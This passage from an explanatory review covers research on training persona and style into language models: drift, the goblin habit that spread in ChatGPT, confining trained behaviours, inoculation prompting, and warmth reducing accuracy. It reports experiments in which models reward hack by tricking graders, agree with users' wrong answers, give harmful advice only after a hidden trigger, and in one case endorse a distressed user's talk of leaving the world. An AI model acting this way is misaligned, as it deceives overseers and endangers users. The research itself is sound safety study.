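A recognisable persona can also produce useless replies. One steered Llama model answered a question about vaccines in long, hyphenated strings of capitals that were sarcastic but barely coherent. Maiya and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge compare pairs of replies for coherence, and kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they reversed the order. The judge found the fine-tuned models' replies more coherent than those from steering in 78 to 94 percent of comparisons. They also beat replies from system prompts in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama and 93 percent for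 Qwen, but only 57 percent for Gemma, about one standard error from an even split.

### One ordinary reply in the conversation

Earlier replies in a conversation also act as examples of how to write. To measure this effect, the researchers had the original model answer a question in its usual style, then had the character-trained version reply to "Tell me more" in the same conversation. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores for the second reply, averaged over the personas.

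| Model | After DPO only | After DPO and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Models trained with DPO alone slipped back into the ordinary assistant's manner more often than models also trained on introspective data. Maiya and colleagues credit the improvement to the introspective data, but that step also added thousands of ten-turn conversations, whereas the DPO step used replies to separate prompts. Practice with longer conversations, or more training of any kind, could explain part of the gain. Training another copy on 12,000 in-character texts from a different source would help settle this.

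"Tell me more" is also a mild test, because it doesn't conflict with the persona and only one reply in the conversation is out of character. A customer who had been crying for forty turns would pull much harder against the persona.

### Which traits a model chooses

Maiya and colleagues measured revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from choices. They chose this over a personality questionnaire because models describe themselves unreliably. They used a system prompt to tell the model to pick one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without naming it. The model then replied to an ordinary user message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the reply showed.

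The researchers collected 25,000 such judgments, covering about 150 traits, and converted them into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. On the usual scale, the probability that trait A wins against trait B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A trait with a score of 1,200 would therefore beat one with a score of 1,000 about 76 percent of the time.

Before training, Qwen preferred methodical and formal traits, Llama often chose a colloquial manner, and Gemma favoured excitable traits. The average rank correlation between the three models' scores was 0.44. It rose to 0.87 after training for the loving persona, so the models' preferences became much more similar. The scores also spread out, meaning that the models favoured some traits and avoided others more strongly. For example, the loving and flourishing personas made arrogance less likely.

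The reliability claim requires such convergence, among other things. But all three models learned from GLM 4.5 Air's replies, so they may have partly converged on that model's habits.

### Doubts about the method

In the study, GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred replies for DPO, judged which traits the models chose, and judged their coherence. A fine-tuned model could score well partly because it sounded like its judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based judging may be circular, and recommend human raters and other judges. They also revised the constitutions after testing early versions, which may have made the final results look somewhat better.

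No model in the study has more than ten billion parameters. *A list of research directions in character training* adds that the researchers trained for traits and did not attempt a full specification like OpenAI's. The researchers state that the method leaves general ability intact, but results on five standard benchmarks only partly support this. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7 percent to about 47.5 with the loving and flourishing personas. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, it rose from 59.5 to about 70. Llama and Gemma mostly changed less with these personas. The misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice, caused larger losses.

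*Character trained models can struggle to generalise* found a more serious limit in an independent test of ten of the personas, using the published models and classifier. In chat, the F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.94, in line with the original results. The same models then worked as agents, calling software tools in a required format to carry out tasks and then sending a final email. When the classifier was given only the text of those emails, its F1 scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. For models trained with DPO alone, the email scores were 0.18 to 0.26.

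The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it might miss sarcasm in an email. In a follow-up, however, most of the gap disappeared when the models drafted an email without the agent set-up. The task instructions and tool calls therefore seem to suppress the persona more than the email format does. Nobody in these tasks asked the model to change its tone. Whether the drop is a fault depends on what the developer wants, since many users would prefer a sarcastic assistant to leave the sarcasm out of their emails.

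### Long conversations

Prompted characters fade as conversations get longer, which researchers call persona drift. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a system prompt for each of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The models then went through more than 100 rounds of conversation. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others consisted of real user requests, such as requests for recipes and travel plans. An LLM judge rated how well each reply matched the character's style and knowledge, and whether the model stayed in character.

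All three ratings fell over the conversation, and fell further when users asked for practical help. On a personality test, the models' answers moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gave without a persona. Every conversation fit within its model's context window, so the character's description was available throughout.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an earlier study that found significant drift within eight rounds. A common explanation is attention decay, in which the instructions at the start lose influence as the conversation grows. Length alone cannot explain the drift, because the interviews and the practical conversations both ran for more than 100 rounds. Practical requests probably also prompt the model to return to its ordinary assistant habits.

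A style trained into the weights should last better than a prompted one, because it does not depend on an instruction that gets further back as the conversation grows. The limited evidence supports this. In their simulated public meetings, Merrill and Srivastava measured how much easier or harder it became to recognise each speaker as the meeting went on. Fine-tuning reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080, and the change was smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons. Speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting progressed. The researchers suggest this happened because the training examples included earlier dialogue, so they resembled a meeting in progress more than one with no dialogue yet.

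*EduPersona* (2025) likewise reports that models fine-tuned to play particular kinds of student kept their traits over a ten-turn English lesson, even without the prompts describing those traits. However, ten turns is short, and the researchers had trained the models for this kind of conversation.

### When the default assistant drifts

Putting a persona in the weights does not make it immovable, as the behaviour of ordinary assistants shows. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also answered them as itself. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and for the default replies, then calculated a direction:

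Assistant Axis = average for default replies − average across all roles

A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default persona. Personas such as reviewers and consultants lie near the default, while ghosts and bards lie far from it. When the researchers pushed the activations far from the default, the models often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to their default when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them included emotional confessions, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests for a particular literary voice. A user who requests a literary voice wants the model to leave its default, so distance along the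 axis is not always a failure.

It can be a serious one, however. In one conversation, a simulated user grew more and more attached to Llama and finally spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. By then, its replies had moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis.

Where a reply falls on the axis seems to depend mainly on the user's latest message, so this drift is less gradual than the word suggests. That message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. What the user says does, however, depend on the conversation so far. The drift can also reverse. After a prompt had turned Qwen into a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its default range, and it then refused a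 harmful request in half of the attempts.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, a form of activation steering that acts only when a model strays too far:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula moves the activation 2 units back towards the assistant. If the position is 7, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent when prompts assigned a harmful persona. Performance on four benchmarks did not fall.

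The study used simulated users, included no leading commercial models, and examined only the standard assistant persona, so it does not show whether a sarcastic or loving default would drift more or less. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relates drift to an argument that post-training never fully defines the assistant, so the model fills the gaps from many inconsistent examples. On that view, a more detailed character should drift less. Maiya and colleagues' introspection step adds such detail, but their conversational test stopped at the second reply.

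### When training continues

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pre-trained behaviour when trained further, a tendency they call elasticity. In their most relevant experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews so that the models would continue reviews in a positive tone. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews and used a classifier to measure how many continuations were positive.

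Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. Most of the drop came within the first few negative reviews. In further tests, the initial drop was faster in larger models and those with more pre-training.

Ji and colleagues compare the model to a set of connected springs, one for each dataset:

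F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD

F is the disturbance caused by new training, |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset, and ΔD is how far the model's predictions move from that dataset. For a given disturbance, the dataset's size multiplied by this movement is the same for every dataset, so if the pre-training text is a million times larger than the style examples, the model moves a million times further from the style than from its pre-training. The derivation depends on an assumption about how text is distributed, and the experiments used small models that are now old. Negative reviews are also the exact opposite of the trained tone, and a positive review is an opinion as much as a style.

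Ordinary new data should usually do less damage than that. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a model is most likely to return to its earlier behaviour when the new examples differ most from what the trained model would have written. If so, training on a chatty product manual would weaken bluntness more than training on a terse one.

Even data with no hostile purpose can weaken what a model has learned. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text. Their scores for the intended values fell, and the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier training brought that rate back to about 2 percent and reversed most of the drop in value scores. The retailer could try the same with examples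 of its blunt replies, adding only 5 percent more data, though the experiment did not test style.

The way a trait was trained may also affect how long it lasts. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual RL data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. When they told the model to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the score of a model given the same amount of standard RL fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt to act as a careful medical adviser improved both models about equally. The training therefore made harmful personas less effective without making the model harder to steer in general.

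The traits also survived further fine-tuning better. After training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a broad test of misaligned behaviour fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a version without the RL. This appears to contradict Ji and colleagues' finding that more training on a trait makes it less stable, but they used SFT on one narrow task, while the OpenAI model's traits were trained across many subjects. Since the comparison version had no such RL, the extra stability might come from extensive RL in general rather than from rewarding those particular traits.

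## Whether a trained style stays in the context it was trained for

The appliance retailer may want bluntness on its help line and nowhere else. It is hard to be sure the bluntness will stay there, because the same weights produce the replies in every context. OpenAI found by accident that a trained habit can spread when it trained ChatGPT for one optional personality. The training gave the model a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared outside that personality.

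### A reward for goblins

ChatGPT users could choose between several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of an increase in goblin and gremlin mentions to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

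A larger increase came with GPT-5.4. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881 percent in the Nerdy personality, 737 percent in Quirky and 265 percent in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

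A playful prompt might produce some goblins by itself, so OpenAI also examined the reinforcement learning. It compared replies to the same task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies that contained neither. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality unintentionally gave higher scores to the replies with either word.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In an invented example, mentions might rise from 10 to 100 per 1,000 Nerdy replies and from 10 to 100 per 100,000 other replies. Both are tenfold increases, although most mentions would still come from Nerdy replies.

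### Why the habit outlived the personality

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in the replies it generates during training. Developers then reuse some of those replies as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, which reinforces the pattern. If a reused reply no longer comes with the Nerdy prompt, training on it does not link goblins to that personality.

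OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking after Nerdy was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its SFT data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Mentions of the creatures became more common again in GPT-5.5, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI used the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, to tell the model not to mention them unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer fairly compares this to a sticking plaster, since an instruction leaves the trained habit in the weights.

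OpenAI does not describe a comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward, so some of the rise may have another cause. Still, the reward audit and the parallel rise during training make OpenAI's explanation the most likely.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a small outside test, asked five GPT models ten times each what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Only 2 of the 50 replies mentioned goblins. The post presents this and similar tests as evidence against a general effect of training, and suggests that coding personas may trigger the mentions. But 50 replies are too few to detect a rare habit, and OpenAI's problem was that goblins appeared in metaphors about other subjects.

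*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that most leaks of this kind will be less obvious, such as a slight bias in formatting, and that they are therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest. The retailer could easily search its condolence letters for "goblin", but it would need a baseline to notice that the letters had become slightly curt.

### A controlled test with 120 models

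In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why some trained behaviours spread to other contexts and others don't. In their account, a default persona influences replies in every context, and each system prompt adds a local persona. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads. If the prompt produces a very different character, training mostly changes the local persona, and the behaviour mostly stays in that context.

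The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' answers to maths problems, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They fine-tuned each of the two models separately for every combination of behaviour and system prompt, using 15 prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", merchant and amnesiac roles, and a string of random characters. The researchers then tested every fine-tuned model under its own training prompt and under the others.

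Their narrowness score measures how well a behaviour stays in its training context:

Narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that ask for the behaviour. Suppose the retailer trains a model to be blunt under a help-line prompt, and 80 percent of its replies there are blunt. Under prompts for condolence letters, recipes and travel plans, the rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent, which average 20, so narrowness is 60 points. If the average were 75, narrowness would be 5. A low score can also mean that the model learned very little, as when 5 percent of replies are blunt under every prompt. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the rates.

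To measure how far each prompt moves a model from its default persona, the researchers gave the untrained model 10,000 web texts under that prompt. They averaged its activations at the last token of the input, then compared this average with the one obtained without a system prompt:

Distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two averages)

The distance is 0 if the averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over a band of middle layers. Unlike a position on the Assistant Axis, the distance does not show in what way a persona differs from the default.

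Training prompts further from the default produced narrower behaviour. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations, which depend less on extreme cases, were lower (0.60 and 0.47). With only 15 prompts per behaviour, a few outliers may account for part of the relationship. Zhao and colleagues say that the strength of the relationship varied between behaviours. They recommend using distance to predict which of several training prompts will confine a behaviour best, but not how far the behaviour will spread.

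A correlation cannot show that distance from the default is the cause. Unusual prompts are also easier for a model to tell apart from other prompts, so it could learn to treat "amnesiac" as a cue for goblins even without a shared default persona.

To find where the behaviours reside, the researchers also replaced some of a trained model's activations with those of the original model. For narrow behaviours, this removed more of what the model had learned when done at the system prompt than at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For broad behaviours, the reverse was true. The marker is the same in every context, so the result fits the researchers' account, but it would also fit a model that had learned the unusual prompts as cues.

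### How earlier training widens later spread

Experiments that change the distance provide stronger evidence. In one, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then with one. The table gives the share of replies that mention goblins, averaged over three choices of that prompt.

| Training | Under the later prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
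| Later prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the later prompt alone barely changed goblin mentions in other contexts, and narrowness was 63.5 points. When the earlier training came first, the same step raised goblin mentions in other contexts by more than 20 points, and narrowness was only 4.8 points.

This overstates how much the spread widened. The rise from 46.4 to 68.0 percent multiplies the odds of a goblin by about 2.5. If the starting rate were one reply in a thousand, the same increase in odds would raise it to only two or three in a thousand, which would look like no spread. So part of the contrast may come from measuring in percentage points.

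Training different behaviours in the two stages largely avoids this problem. Teaching the goblin behaviour first, with no system prompt, reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 to 7.4 points. It also moved the personas of the later prompts closer to the default.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a given prompt as it would with no system prompt. This brings the prompt's persona closer to the default without teaching any of the four behaviours. They then taught the model the behaviours under that prompt. The table gives the results when the prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The last row is a control in which the first stage involved two unrelated personas.

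| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Nerdy made to match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Nerdy made to match the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Echo made to match the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default reduced narrowness in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. This is good evidence that closeness to the default, or something that changes with it, affects how far behaviour spreads. The evidence is weaker for sycophancy, because narrowness also fell by 9 points in the control, where the distance from the default hardly changed. The effect was smallest for goblins, where removing almost all of the distance lowered narrowness by only about 11 points.

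### Whether this explains OpenAI's goblins

The small models seem at first to behave quite unlike ChatGPT. When researchers trained them on goblins under the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly in that context, with a narrowness of 61.9 points.

Some of the disagreement arises because OpenAI reported relative growth, whereas narrowness is a difference in percentage points. If goblins appeared in 0.01 percent of ordinary replies before training and 0.4 percent afterwards, that would be a fortyfold increase, but it would lower narrowness by less than half a point. OpenAI has so many users that it would hear about even an increase of that size.

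Training history may also matter. Companies train assistants at length in contexts close to the default, and some of the model-written replies that OpenAI reused contained goblins. If those replies taught the habit in ordinary contexts, later training for a playful personality could have spread it further, as in the two-stage experiment. But the small models learned from examples that all contained a goblin, under one fixed prompt at a time, whereas OpenAI's model was trained on many kinds of task with a reward that only tended to favour goblins. For GPT-5.5, a simpler explanation is that its training examples contained goblins.

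The persona account is therefore a plausible but untested explanation of the OpenAI case. It also covers only contexts set by a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it applies when the context comes from earlier turns or from how a user frames a request.

### Penalising changes to the default

If training spreads by changing the default persona, a developer could try to hold that persona still. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a penalty to the usual loss:

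Loss = SFT loss under the training prompt + D(p₀, p) under the default context

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for each possible next token, and p is the trained model's. The penalty D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p₀ × ln(p₀ ÷ p) over all tokens, and it is zero if training changes none of the probabilities. Suppose that, with no system prompt, the original model would continue "There's a …" with "glitch" 90 percent of the time and "goblin" 10 percent. If training makes the two words equally likely, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37.

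The researchers tested this on goblins trained under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which behaviour normally spreads widely.

| Model | Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

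Mixing in replies that the original model generated with no system prompt worked about as well. Reward hacking was harder to confine in Llama. It still appeared in 24.5 percent of Llama's solutions under other prompts, compared with 87.1 percent after ordinary training.

In an RL experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a grader it could trick. With ordinary RL, the model cheated in 42 to 55 percent of solutions, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2 percent. Accuracy averaged about 44 percent with or without the penalty, up from 39.5 percent before training. A more common penalty, which holds the model to its original behaviour under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but left accuracy at about 40 percent.

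Setting the weight of the new penalty too high loses some of that accuracy. The method also needs a frozen copy of the original model and extra computation under the default context. A more important drawback for style is that the trained behaviour can disappear under the training prompt too. This happened to cheating in the RL experiment, possibly because the model rarely tried it and so had few chances to earn a reward for it. Losing the behaviour is welcome in the case of cheating, but a penalty that kept goblins out of ChatGPT might also have made it harder to train a playful Nerdy personality. The method also does not suit a retailer that wants bluntness to be the default, because the penalty is meant to prevent such a change.

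Confining a trained behaviour more reliably to its context can also help someone hide bad behaviour. When the researchers trained Llama to give harmful advice only after a trigger, such as a particular date, the penalty reduced the share of harmful answers without the trigger from 28–49 percent to less than 5 percent. With the trigger, the share stayed at around 60 percent or more.

### Spread from one topic to another

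Contexts differ in subject as well as in their system prompt. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, such as medicine, then tested them on others, such as home repairs. For a given pair of topics, the rates in different models and training runs fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

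The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that was sycophantic in 84 percent of its medical answers would be sycophantic in about 54 percent of its answers on the new topic. Reducing the medical rate to 50 percent would lower the rate on the new topic to about 31 percent.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the size of a LoRA adapter mostly moved models along the line, so these settings limited the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers worked better, giving a lower β than training the first three or all of them. Sycophancy appeared about as often on new topics as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers changed. Sycophancy is closer to style than unsafe advice is, so this result is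 discouraging for a developer who wants to keep a tone to one subject.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts to limit how far an unwanted trait spreads. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait, trains the model on the original replies, and removes the instruction at deployment.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on style by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths questions, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model also used Spanish and capitals for unrelated requests. When every training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to capitalise instead, the model later answered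 in Spanish without capitals. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, because the Spanish instruction also weakened its learning of capitals. This did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

The likely reason is that SFT pushes less on tokens that are already probable. If the instruction raises the probability of a reply's first Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the push on that word falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this explaining the trait away and measures it by how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the whole reply.

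If so, instructions that draw out a trait more strongly should suppress it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of their instructions drew out the behaviour beforehand, so they could not use this rule to choose one.

The effect of a training instruction can depend heavily on its wording. In an experiment where Gemma 2B learned to agree with users' maths answers, training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced later sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise less afterwards, but mostly did not stop it from agreeing with wrong answers.

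Some prompts can also bring back a trait after inoculation. In one test in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 2 percent of the time without a system prompt, compared with 11 percent for models trained without inoculation. With some system prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13 percent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that revive a trait most strongly tend to produce activations similar to those from the training context. This correlation fits the idea that behaviour spreads between similar contexts. Inventing a word for the training context does not solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that resembled the training prompts but omitted the word still increased misaligned behaviour.

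*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow these triggers by adding the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The other examples get ordinary prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the instruction, so that training also includes prompts that should not set off the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing the instruction with adapters, partly because instructions often fail to draw out the trait.

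Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only with supervised fine-tuning, and it did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment. Cheating still appeared in 23 to 45 percent of solutions, with large differences between runs, and the gain in accuracy disappeared. The developer also has to know which trait to name. OpenAI, for example, could have asked for goblins during training only if someone had already noticed that the reward favoured them.

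## What else changes when a style is trained in

Even if the appliance retailer trained a model to be reliably blunt on the help line and nowhere else, its advice about washing machines could get worse. Maiya and colleagues saw some benchmark scores fall after character training. The most direct evidence on such side effects comes from a dispute over training models to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) that models trained this way make more factual errors and agree more often with users' mistakes. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues reply in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that training on similar conversations without changing their tone does about as much damage.

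### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that people had with ChatGPT. They took equal numbers of six kinds, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies as a close friend might word them, with empathy, reassurance and informal language, and told it to keep every fact. They compared 50 rewrites with the originals. They used SFT on the rewrites, with two passes through the data, to train Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

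To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used a small language model to calculate how much more likely each reply was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The test questions covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling or suggested a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France was London. The table shows the average difference in error rate between the warm models and the originals.

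| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and must partly reflect particular models and conditions. An increase of 7 points is still large, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent across the tasks. Of the 11-point increase for false beliefs, only about 4 points are extra agreement with the user, because warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user suggested nothing.

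*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the study's preprint, includes some of the replies. When asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama-70B opened with "I'm so glad you reached out" and then warned that many such products can contain it.

### What the warmth study ruled out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school maths problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

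The most important control was cold fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and condition. If training on ShareGPT conversations were enough to cause the extra errors, the cold models should have made them too.

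This comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o. Cold training was unstable at the learning-rate multiplier used for the warm version, so the researchers lowered it from 0.25 to 0.1. The gentler training may partly explain why the cold GPT-4o lost so little accuracy. The two open-weight models were trained with the same settings for both tones.

The researchers also used a system prompt, instead of training, to ask the original models to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, but when users stated false beliefs it dropped by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B.

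### Training on the replies as they were

Shi and colleagues argue that the study lacked a control in which models train on the original replies. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train two versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen3, all with about eight billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and the other on warm rewrites.

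They also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples to match the tests, partly using training questions from benchmarks such as GSM8K and MedQA. GPT-4o answered these either warmly throughout or in an "adaptive" tone, which was direct for maths, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

The table shows the published scores averaged over the three models. Honesty here means that a model under pressure to mislead does not contradict what it otherwise says is true. An LLM judge rated empathy from 1 to 5 in replies to mental health questions.

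| Test | Before training | ShareGPT, original replies | ShareGPT, warm | Matched data, warm | Matched data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 76% | 74% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% | 66% | 68% |
| Honesty | 50% | 46% | 55% | 35% | 52% |
| Empathy | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy at least as much as training on the warm ones. Most of the loss disappeared with the matched data, even when every reply was warm.

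Warm training on the matched data reduced honesty in all three models, from 50 to 27 percent in Llama, 31 to 22 percent in Qwen3 and 68 to 55 percent in DeepSeek. The adaptive versions, trained on the same questions, scored 42, 51 and 62 percent respectively. Warmth may explain the lower scores, but the adaptive data also contained firm corrections of mistaken users, which could have taught honesty directly.

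Matched training with an adaptive tone improves empathy and reliability only for some models and tests, although the paper's abstract reports improvements in both. The empathy score rose slightly in Llama and DeepSeek but fell by 0.26 in Qwen3, and accuracy on MedQA fell in all three.

### The two causal arguments

Ibrahim and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rewriting a reply changes its tone but not its content.
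2. Models trained on warm rewrites make more errors than the originals.
3. Models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations do not.
4. The conversations and the training procedure are therefore not enough to cause the errors, so the warmth is responsible.

The first premise depends on GPT-4o having followed its instructions, and on a check of 50 replies. If GPT-4o sometimes added a reassuring but unfounded remark, the models learned bad content along with the tone. The conclusion also may not follow from the third premise, because training on short, factual answers in a cold style could offset damage that the ShareGPT data would otherwise have done.

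Shi and colleagues reason from a different comparison:

1. Training on warm rewrites changes both a model's tone and the kind of text it practises on.
2. Training on the original replies changes only the kind of text.
3. That change alone lowers accuracy about as much.
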